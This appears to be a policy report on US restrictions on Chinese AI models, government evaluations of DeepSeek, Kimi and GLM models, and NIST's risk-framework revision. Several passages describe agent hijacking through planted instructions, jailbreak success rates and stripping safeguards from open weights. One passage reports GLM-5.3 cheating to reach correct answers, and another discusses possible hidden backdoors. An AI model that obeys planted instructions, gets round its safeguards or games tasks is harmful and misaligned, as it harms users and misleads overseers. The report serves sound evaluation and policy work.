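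Mullin's order of July 2026, issued under the 2018 supply chain law, extended the ban to civilian agencies. DHS made it public only in October, in the Federal Register (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). Agencies had to stop buying DeepSeek's products at once and, within 60 days, either remove those they had or ask for an exception. Bot Mutiny notes that DHS didn't explain how it would count the 60 days. If the period began on 24 July, the date on the order, it ended four weeks before the public notice.

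The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". If an American firm sold an agency a document search tool that runs R1 in a Virginia data center, the agency would apparently have to remove it or request an exception, even though no documents would leave the country. Mullin's reasons, as Bot Mutiny quotes them, are data collection, malware and security flaws. Only malware and flaws in the model itself would apply to the search tool.

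Private companies can still use Chinese models in their other work. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government was relying on procurement bans, technical defenses and competition from American open models.

### Distillation

The five dangers concern Americans who use Chinese models. In 2026 federal agencies also began to treat it as a security threat when Chinese companies distill American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers.

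In September the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

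The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to companies using it on a huge scale, against the developers' terms of use, and through middlemen who hide where the requests come from. They advised American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share information and "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers. An honest customer mistaken for a copier would then get worse answers without knowing why.

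The agencies conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. Scale alone doesn't prove this, since even 100 billion tokens would be less than 1% of the 15 trillion used to train the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. The claim is more plausible if it refers to the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason or write code. Those stages need much less data, and a relatively small number of excellent answers can make a big difference.

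Some of the advisory's dates are also hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it says DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Even if the list is wrong, the general accusation could still be true, but the list is weak evidence about how DeepSeek made the original R1.

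The agencies mainly describe harm to "U.S. technological leadership". Copying a model's answers can also be a security problem in the ordinary sense, because the copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. But learning from Claude how to build a legal research tool, as a Chinese company did, doesn't make the tool dangerous to its users.

The advisory imposed no penalties. Zhou wrote in October that the government had not responded to distillation by adding the companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organizations. That month the government sanctioned five Chinese entities over trade secrets that Ding Linwei, a former Google engineer, had stolen. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential files.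 This was conventional theft, and a jury had convicted him in January. It is less obvious which law distillers break, because they collect answers that the model gives them.

### Is origin a good guide to risk?

The case for judging a model by its origin is strongest where testing can't settle the matter. Testing DeepSeek's chatbot can't show whether Chinese officials will demand its user records next year, and testers can't prove that a model has no backdoor. An agency that has American alternatives gives up little by avoiding the risk, and looking up a company's headquarters is much easier than searching a model's billions of parameters for hidden behavior. Officials used similar reasoning about Kaspersky, whose antivirus software had deep access to the computers it protected.

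China's commerce ministry calls the DHS order discriminatory and says the United States is "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry is defending Chinese companies, but the charge of protectionism has some basis. The center's job includes tracking how widely people adopt foreign AI, and the distillation advisory is largely about American companies' lead. The bans are weaker evidence, because they cover government systems and contracts and leave the much larger private market open.

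A more damaging criticism is that the bans target the wrong thing. Johnson points out that some of Mullin's privacy concerns could apply to American models too, and that DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer named in the order, although Moonshot AI and Alibaba have also worried security officials. A civilian agency could comply by switching from DeepSeek's online service to Alibaba's, and its data might still end up in China.

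A model's origin is also becoming harder to define. An American company can download a Chinese model, retrain it and sell it under another name. If the distillation advisory is right, Chinese companies have built their models partly from answers by Claude and GPT. The bans differ in how they treat modified models. Mullin included products that other companies build on DeepSeek, while the defense act refers to AI "developed by" DeepSeek or High Flyer, which leaves unclear whether an American company's modified version counts.

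A model's origin is a better proxy for some dangers than for others. It is a good proxy for the risk of data being sent to China, because that risk depends on where the servers are and whose laws the company must obey. It is a reasonable proxy for the risk of backdoors, at least until testers get better at finding them. It is a poor substitute for testing for weak defenses or slanted answers, because testers can measure both directly in American and Chinese models alike.

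## What have government tests of Chinese models found?

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese AI on 30 September 2025, two months after the Action Plan called for one. The evaluation found that DeepSeek's models were less capable than the best American models, much easier to hijack into acting against their users and more likely to repeat the Chinese government's positions. By September 2026 the center had published at least five more assessments of Chinese models, with more mixed results. One model was cheaper to use than its closest American equivalent, another was fairly hard to hijack, and the gap with American models in hacking ability had shrunk.

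### The DeepSeek evaluation

The center tested three DeepSeek models: R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss has open weights. The center used 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some were public, and others the center built with universities and other federal agencies.

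According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), the center ran the weights on machines it controlled. That can only be true of the open models, since OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 secret and sell access online. The results therefore describe DeepSeek's models, not its app or its servers in China.

The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. CAISI reprinted many of the scores that December, when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

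| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
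| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek's hacking scores support Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statement that it was "trailing far behind". However, its V3.1 model came within about a point of the best American model on MMLU-Pro and beat Opus 4 on the science test and both mathematics tests.

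The finding on cost surprised many people because DeepSeek was known for low prices. Across 13 benchmarks, an American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. An article from the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC objected that the center had compared prices for online access, although anyone can run DeepSeek's models on their own computers. It added that DeepSeek had just released newer models at less than half the price. The first objection matters mainly to organizations that already own the necessary chips, since others would have to pay for them. The second is stronger, although any evaluation takes time and DeepSeek releases models often.

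### Hijacking and jailbreaking

The largest differences were in security. Agent hijacking means hiding instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. NIST explains that this works because an agent usually receives its orders and the material it is working on as a single input.

To test how easily agents can be hijacked, the center gives an agent an ordinary task in a simulated office, plants an attacker's instruction in the data, and measures the share of scenarios in which the agent follows it. Agents running on R1-0528, the most resistant DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as those running on leading American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details, all inside the simulation.

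"Twelve times" could mean 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%, so the ratio alone can make a rare event sound common. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives a rate of 48% for V3.1 in the phishing test, so at least some of these attacks succeeded often.

The center also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its rules. When the center used one common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. These figures don't show how much the answers would have helped a criminal. In later tests, the center measured how much relevant detail the answers contained.

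Under NIST's 2023 framework, hijacking would have counted as a security problem and jailbreaking mostly as a safety one, so the AI Safety Institute would have had good reason to run both tests.

### Political narratives and downloads

According to Daily Security Review, the center measured political slant by asking the models 190 sensitive questions and checking the answers for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) positions. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" CCP narratives as the American models did.

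CAISI explained its scoring more fully in the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation. Each question has a list of party talking points, and a model's score is the average percentage of those points that its answers agree with. If a question has five talking points and the answer agrees with one, the model scores 20% on that question.

Writing those lists is easier for a well-documented event than for a disputed policy question. The test also covers only one government's claims, so it can't show whether American models favor the US government's.

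Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The center had expanded its set of questions by then, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the September report. A developer trying to influence foreigners would presumably slant the English answers most, so the higher score in Chinese makes Moonshot's model look more like the product of Chinese censorship rules, Chinese-language training data, or both.

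The center reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Downloads are a rough measure of adoption, because one company can download a model once and serve millions of people. The download figures are also less alarming when American open models are included. In its first month, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads as R1 had in its own first month, but less than 5% as many as the American gpt-oss, which means gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1.

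### The evaluations of 2026

| Model (developer) | Published | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 1 May 2026 | About 8 months behind leading American models |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 17 July 2026 | Probably the most capable open model at its release; mixed safeguards |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 23 July 2026 | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, well below the leading American models |
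| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 17 September 2026 | The open model most capable of hacking so far |

For V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) combined the results of many benchmarks with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

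If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. The statisticians find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then put the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so the difference in odds is:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

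The eight-month lag is based on a comparison with GPT-5, an American model at V4 Pro's level that OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched models that were only about two months old.

The finding on cost was the reverse of the one in 2025. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and across all seven it ranged from 53% less expensive to 41% more. The center compared it with GPT-5.4 mini because that was the only American model it found that performed about as well and didn't cost much more per token. The center's decision to publish this result suggests that it wasn't set on making Chinese models look bad.

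CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed of the later reports on security. For each of four malicious tasks and three ways of delivering the attack (emails, calendar events and documents), the testers used a trial round to pick the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then used it in the real test. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

A developer can train a model to recognize well-known attacks, so the center also used software that keeps generating new ones. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open models tested but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task, with five runs.

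GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks the center gave it that involved building working attacks on software without a stated criminal purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail.

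Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

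With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is more informative, and so is a second test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. In that test, the leading models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. The simulated network in the first test had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so succeeding there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-run company.

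### GLM-5.3 and the independent tests

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and released the weights about two weeks later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the center, in its assessment of 17 September, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. In early December, the assessment was still the newest one of a Chinese model on NIST's list of the center's publications.

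Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done about five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic gains commercially from this comparison, so tests by outsiders are stronger evidence.

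Several tests have measured GLM-5.3's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and their results mostly agree. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

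Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Pogorelec (2026) describes this behavior as cheating in the headline *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. This is a safety problem in the older sense because it can happen without an attacker.

The UK AI Security Institute estimated that in hacking, GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The center's figure of eight months for V4 Pro doesn't contradict this, since it covers a different model and includes science, mathematics and abstract reasoning as well.

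In November 2026 two House committees concluded that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. The evidence supports their conclusion that the gap had shrunk to less than six months. But calling any gap of that size safe is harder to defend, because attackers don't need the best model if an older one can already break into their target.

### Were the comparisons fair?

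A popular online thread called the V4 Pro evaluation a "hit piece". Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) summarizes the complaint that private benchmarks put open models at a disadvantage because their developers can't prepare for them. The center answered that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance. That rules out dropping tests that DeepSeek did well on, but it doesn't show that the set was balanced.

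On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, V4 Pro got 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 79%. On PortBench, the center's private one, V4 Pro got 44% and Opus 4.6 got 60%. GPT-5.4 mini, a closed American model, scored about the same as V4 Pro, with 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one. The wider gap on PortBench is therefore not good evidence of the bias the critics describe, since the test was evidently harder for weaker models in general, whether their weights were open or not.

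The security comparisons have a more serious weakness. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, the center tested American models as the public gets them, including any separate filters their developers run to block dangerous requests. It tested GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without any filters Z.ai may use on its own service, and warned that results on that service might differ. The comparison is fair for a business choosing between an American subscription and a free download, but less fair as a measure of how carefully each company trained its model.

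*Security Stress Test*, an independent study published by the research group FAR.AI, partly fills this gap for V4 Pro by testing the model through DeepSeek's official online service. Its three attack methods succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested and left the model almost as capable as before. So downloading the weights, as the center did, does not fully explain DeepSeek's weak safeguards.

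For the capability tests, the center switched off the American developers' separate filters to measure the most the models could do. The scores therefore come from versions that ordinary customers can't use. A criminal might find an open Chinese model more useful than a stronger American one that blocks their requests.

### Do American open models have the same problem?

In 2025, gpt-oss was the obvious American model to compare with DeepSeek's, since anyone can download it too. V3.1 beat it on six of the eight benchmarks in the table above, losing only on hacking. NIST's announcement gives no separate security figures for gpt-oss. The "12 times" for hijacking compares DeepSeek with "frontier" American models, and the 8% for jailbreaking is a combined figure for the reference models, so a buyer can't tell from either number whether an American open model would have been safer.

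Users can remove the refusals from any open model, wherever it comes from and however well it resists jailbreaks, as the GLM-5.2 report warns. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the House's China committee, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars. The same method would work on gpt-oss. The main difference is that GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking, so removing its safeguards helps an attacker more.

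The victim of a hijacking, by contrast, is usually the person running the agent, who has good reason to leave its defenses in place. GLM-5.2's results show that a developer's work before release makes a real difference against hijacking. Closed models can also be vulnerable. In one large attack competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly vulnerable even though it was among the most capable models.

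### Neglect, malice and backdoors

Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed why relying on "foreign AI" was dangerous. The center had tested three models from one company, so the results were no evidence about French or Canadian models and little evidence about other Chinese ones. They also did not explain why DeepSeek's defenses were weak.

Too little safety work is the simpler explanation. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests and ignore planted instructions takes time and money, and a company trying to catch up with richer rivals may spend both on capability instead. Weak safeguards would also serve Beijing poorly as a weapon, since anyone can exploit them, including criminals who attack Chinese users. And if the Chinese government wanted its companies' models to be easy to hijack, it would be strange for it to allow GLM-5.2.

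Z.ai's conduct fits this explanation fairly well, though the explanation reflects poorly on the company. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws, then held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls and gave selected security partners early access. A company that wanted to arm hackers would have little reason to wait. But the controls were evidently still too weak after two weeks, and Z.ai released the weights anyway.

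When the NSA, CISA and the FBI called Chinese developers' tactics "malicious", they meant distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Censorship is also deliberate, at least where a developer trains a model to follow Chinese rules, but it is different from planting a security flaw.

The center is tasked with looking for backdoors, but it doesn't report any in its published findings on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM-5.2, or describe a test designed to find one. Its hijacking tests measure whether an outsider can take over an agent, so a model with a backdoor could pass them all.

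A more direct test would give a model the same programming job many times, changing only a detail such as the customer's name. If the code for a US Navy contractor had more security holes than the code for a supermarket, the difference would be hard to explain by neglect. The House committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Their report has a classified annex, so the government may have unpublished evidence on this.

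## What was NIST told to delete from its risk framework, and was it there?

In its July 2025 Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". Neither "misinformation" nor "climate change" appears in the text of the framework. The phrase "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" appears twice, in the heading of a category about staffing and in a list of experts who might help design an AI system.

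NIST has very little to delete if it removes only the words listed in the instruction, but it could delete a great deal if it removes the subjects they refer to, because the framework and its companion documents cover unfair outcomes, false content and environmental damage. NIST hasn't shown which it intends, and it had apparently published no revised draft by early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the plan.

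### A word-by-word check

The table covers the running text of version 1.0, from January 2023, but not the labels inside its diagrams.

| Word or phrase | Uses | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| misinformation | 0 | |
| disinformation | 0 | |
| climate | 0 | |
| diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility | 2 | The heading of the category GOVERN 3, and a list of experts in an appendix |
| diversity (all uses) | 7 | Passages on teams, experts and outside advice |
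| equity (all uses) | 4 | The two phrases above, the definition of fairness, and a list of social values |
| planet | 8 | Mostly lists of what AI might affect |

Within days, CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, pointed out in its summary of the plan that the framework "does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation".

All seven uses of "diversity" in the framework concern the people who manage AI risks or the advice they get. NIST did not use the framework to ask developers to make a chatbot's answers or an image generator's pictures more diverse. Yet the White House put the instruction to delete these references in a part of the plan about what AI systems say.

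### What the framework does cover

The framework can refer to a subject without using the White House's word for it. In the opening summary, NIST warns that AI systems without proper controls can "amplify, perpetuate, or exacerbate inequitable or undesirable outcomes", and adds that well-controlled systems can reduce them. NIST also lists fairness, with harmful bias managed, as one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

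The passage closest to the White House's wording is GOVERN 3, one of six categories under the Govern function. In it, NIST wants organizations to prioritize workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks, mainly because people with different backgrounds and training are more likely to question each other's assumptions and notice problems early.

Only one of GOVERN 3's two parts is about diversity. GOVERN 3.1 recommends a team with a mix of "demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise, and backgrounds". GOVERN 3.2 is about defining who oversees an AI system and how people and machines share the work. If NIST deleted the whole category to remove its heading, it would also delete some of the framework's guidance on human oversight, which the White House presumably did not want.

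NIST lists "the environment, and the planet" among the things AI can harm, names sustainability as a core idea of responsible AI, and asks organizations to assess the environmental impact of training and running their models. An appendix mentions the environmental effect of heavy computing. None of this is specifically about the climate. A data center powered entirely by nuclear energy still has an environmental impact if it drains a town's water supply.

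The framework mentions false information only as a matter of accuracy. A "valid and reliable" system does its job correctly, so the invented test result in the hospital example would be a failure of validity. Calling that passage a reference to misinformation would be odd, at least as politicians use the term.

### The Generative AI Profile and the Playbook

NIST did write about misinformation in its Generative AI Profile of July 2024. Under "information integrity", it defined misinformation as false or misleading content produced or spread unintentionally, and disinformation as the deliberate kind. One of its examples is a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which spread widely and briefly pushed down the stock market.

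Harmful bias also has its own section. NIST reported that image generators showed too few women, members of racial minorities and people with disabilities when users asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers or judges. NIST acknowledged in a footnote that people can disagree about when a difference between groups counts as a harm, so it chose examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would be without the AI system.

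Even the section on environmental impacts, which deals with energy and carbon emissions, doesn't use the word "climate". NIST cited an estimate there that training a single large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights between San Francisco and New York, but acknowledged that there was no agreed method for making such estimates.

It is unclear whether the White House's instruction covers the Profile. The plan names only the "NIST AI Risk Management Framework", and NIST describes the task in a notice on its website as revising "the NIST AI RMF (1.0)". Read literally, the instruction does not cover the Profile, which is a separate publication with its own number.

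There are also reasons to include the Profile. Its title begins with "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework", and under NIST's numbering system a version number applies to the framework "and its companion documents". The Profile also reprints parts of the framework, including a passage on demographic diversity, so NIST would have to update it if those parts changed. "Misinformation" appears in the Profile but not in the framework, so the plan's drafters may well have thought of the two as one document, or they may not have checked whether the word was in the framework.

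Officials could also act on the Profile through the review that Trump ordered in January 2025. The review covers it because NIST wrote it on Biden's orders.

The Playbook is easier to change. It is an online collection of suggested actions for carrying out the framework, including the items on fairness and environmental impact. NIST planned from the start to update it often and to review public comments twice a year. It could therefore remove a suggestion about bias testing or carbon emissions without issuing a new version of the framework, and few people outside the field would notice. If NIST deleted the underlying items from the framework, the Playbook's advice on them would no longer correspond to anything in it.

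### Is naming a risk a form of censorship?

The White House gave free speech as its reason. Just above the instruction, in the text AGORA reproduces, it wrote that developers must build AI systems "with freedom of speech and expression in mind" and that government policy must not interfere with that freedom. It also wanted the AI that agencies buy to reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas".

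The worry behind the instruction is reasonable, because officials can be wrong about what is false, and a company that wants government contracts may follow voluntary advice as if it were law. Biden had also planned to make parts of the guidelines based on the AI RMF mandatory for critical infrastructure. A cautious company might then train its chatbot to avoid disputed subjects, and users would lose access to lawful opinions even though no official had banned them.

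Parts of the Profile give this worry some basis. NIST suggested that companies decide which kinds of questions a system should refuse to answer. It also suggested that they plan how to halt any system that poses an unacceptable risk, and marked that suggestion as relevant to information integrity as well as to weapons and hacking. A critic could fairly say that the government was encouraging companies to treat false speech as a reason to shut down a product.

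One reply is that naming a risk isn't censorship. NIST can't fine anyone or order a company to delete anything. Many of its suggestions on information integrity concern provenance, meaning where content came from and who has changed it. Labeling a photograph as synthetic doesn't take it offline. NIST's definition of misinformation also covers mistakes made by AI, such as court cases that chatbots have made up, and correcting those doesn't silence anybody.

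I find this reply convincing for the framework, which doesn't discuss misinformation, and a little less convincing for the Profile. But free speech doesn't explain the whole instruction for either document. Measuring a model's electricity use doesn't limit what anyone can say, so the White House needed a different reason for including climate change, and it didn't give one in that passage.

Two items below the deletion instruction, the White House also asked the center to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. That work requires officials to decide which statements are false, a power the White House objected to when the subject was misinformation in general.

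### Where the revision stands

NIST's notice says that "a revised version is in progress" and repeats the White House's list of subjects, but gives no date. The framework's main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, had a similar line in 2026 and still offered version 1.0 for download.

Some consultants have written about "version 1.1" as if it were imminent. One guide for company risk managers, *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), acknowledges that no such version had been published by late March. Another online guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, lists a revision as either 1.1 or 2.0 and notes that NIST has announced no timetable for a draft.

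The version number would give readers some idea of how much NIST had changed, because NIST uses the first digit for major revisions and the second for minor ones. Removing a heading and a job description would presumably produce version 1.1, but removing one of the seven characteristics would be hard to describe as minor. NIST also promised to record every change in a table with the date and a description, so readers should be able to see what was removed.

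NIST has published other work in the meantime. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on "trustworthy AI" in critical infrastructure, which builds on the framework it is supposed to be rewriting. In August it asked for comments on a draft method for evaluating AI systems. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents that draft as a response to the AI RMF's call for better testing.

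In November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalog of attacks on AI systems, particularly agents, with comments due by 18 December. It also published the findings of its May workshop on AI incidents. NIST attributes the workshop report to a federal directive and links to the Action Plan. So NIST has finished at least one security-related document that grew out of the same plan, but has not yet made the deletions.

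NIST hasn't explained the delay. Removing the two uses of the diversity phrase would take a few minutes, so either NIST is planning larger changes or the task isn't a high priority. Consultation could also account for some of the time. Before releasing version 1.0, NIST published a request for information, a concept paper and two drafts, and held three workshops. It also committed to updating the framework through an "open, transparent process", and deleting passages without public notice would break that commitment.

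A revised edition of the framework may need a new title as well as fewer references to diversity, because of Trump's September 2026 order on the term "super intelligence." In *AI by any other name?*, a legal analysis for privacy professionals, Dickey says the order creates a terminology problem for company governance programs but leaves legal definitions unchanged. NIST's renamed general AI page still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name.

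### What depends on the text

A voluntary framework can gain legal force when a law refers to it. Some state laws offer companies a safe harbor, which protects them from liability if they follow a recognized standard.

As first passed, Colorado's 2024 act on AI and discrimination gave a company a defense if it found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed the latest version of the AI RMF or a comparable framework. The state has since amended the act, so the details may have changed. Texas's 2025 act has a similar defense but refers to the latest version of the Generative AI Profile.

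Because the state laws refer to the latest version of NIST's guidance, a company may be able to do less and still qualify for protection if NIST removes something from it, even though no state legislator has voted for the change. In Colorado, a company might defend itself against a discrimination claim by following a federal framework that no longer covered discrimination. In Texas, whether the instruction applies to the Profile could affect who wins a lawsuit.

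Both states accept other recognized frameworks, so a cautious company could rely on an international standard instead. That limits the damage from a bad revision, but it could also reduce NIST's influence. A company with customers in several countries has little reason to follow a federal framework that covers less than the alternatives.

Companies also build their internal rules around NIST's numbering. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) is a table that matches each item in the AI RMF with controls from a catalog that companies use for security and privacy. A compliance officer can look up an item such as GOVERN 1.1 and see which of the company's existing procedures help satisfy it. If NIST deleted or renumbered items, somebody would have to redo the table and every contract, audit form and training course based on it. Small wording changes would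 cause much less trouble.

NIST publishes translations of the framework and "crosswalks", which match its contents with those of other standards. The framework also takes its definitions of social responsibility and sustainability from the International Organization for Standardization, and its "People & Planet" category from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Those bodies won't change their texts because of the Action Plan, so dropping the borrowed passages would make the framework less consistent with the international standards NIST has promised to align with.

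The government may already be describing the framework a little differently. In May 2026 a national contact point added an entry, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), to the OECD's policy database. It gives reliability, safety, security, resilience, accountability and transparency as examples of trustworthiness, but not fairness. This is weak evidence of a change in policy, because the list is only a set of examples and also omits privacy and explainability. The entry still mentions "societal impacts".

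### A hiring tool under two revisions

NIST itself suggests hiring as a subject for a specialized version of the framework, and it is a good test of what the revision could change. Suppose a company uses a program to choose which job applicants to interview. Out of 400 men and 400 women, it picks 100 men and 60 women. The selection rates are:

men: 100 / 400 = 25%

women: 60 / 400 = 15%

Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives 0.6. In guidelines from 1978, federal agencies treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. If the program were equally likely to pick men and women, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a thousand. The result doesn't prove that the program is unfair, since the two groups might differ in relevant experience, but the company should find out why the gap exists.

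Under version 1.0, the company has a clear reason to run this test, because MEASURE 2.11, an item in the Measure function, calls for evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results. NIST's chapter on fairness also helps the company diagnose bias, which can come from an organization's habits, from unrepresentative data or from the way people interpret a score. NIST stresses that each can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. For example, the program might have learned from ten years of records in which the company mostly hired men.

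If NIST deletes only the words on the White House's list, it would give GOVERN 3 a new heading, remove the mention of diversity experts from the appendix, and perhaps cut "and equity" from the definition of fairness. MEASURE 2.11 would stay, so the company would run the same test and still get 0.6.

The loss in this version is harder to measure. Without the advice to assemble a varied team, the company may not think of every comparison it should make. NIST warns that a system with somewhat balanced results can still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. If the program scores recorded video interviews, it could put a deaf applicant at a disadvantage that comparing men and women would not reveal. Someone who has worked with deaf applicants would be more likely to ask about it.

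If NIST instead cuts the whole fairness characteristic, it will remove both MEASURE 2.11 and the chapter on bias. A careful company could still find reasons in the rest of the framework to run the test. There, NIST asks organizations to understand their legal duties, which include laws against discrimination in hiring, and says that accuracy measurements may include separate results for different segments of the data.

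Accuracy is a poor replacement for fairness here, though. Suppose the developer measures the program's accuracy against the company's past decisions and finds that it matches them 90% of the time for both men and women. If the recruiters who made those decisions preferred men, the program reproduces that preference, and the ratio is still 0.6.

The employer would remain subject to discrimination law whatever NIST did. The change would affect the firm that sells the program more, because it could truthfully tell customers that it had tested for every characteristic on NIST's list even if it had never compared the results for men and women.

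## How did "ideological bias" become a federal concern about AI?

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. The Action Plan, released the same day, instructs NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. It also instructs agencies to contract only with developers whose systems are free from "top-down ideological bias", according to AGORA's copy of the plan.

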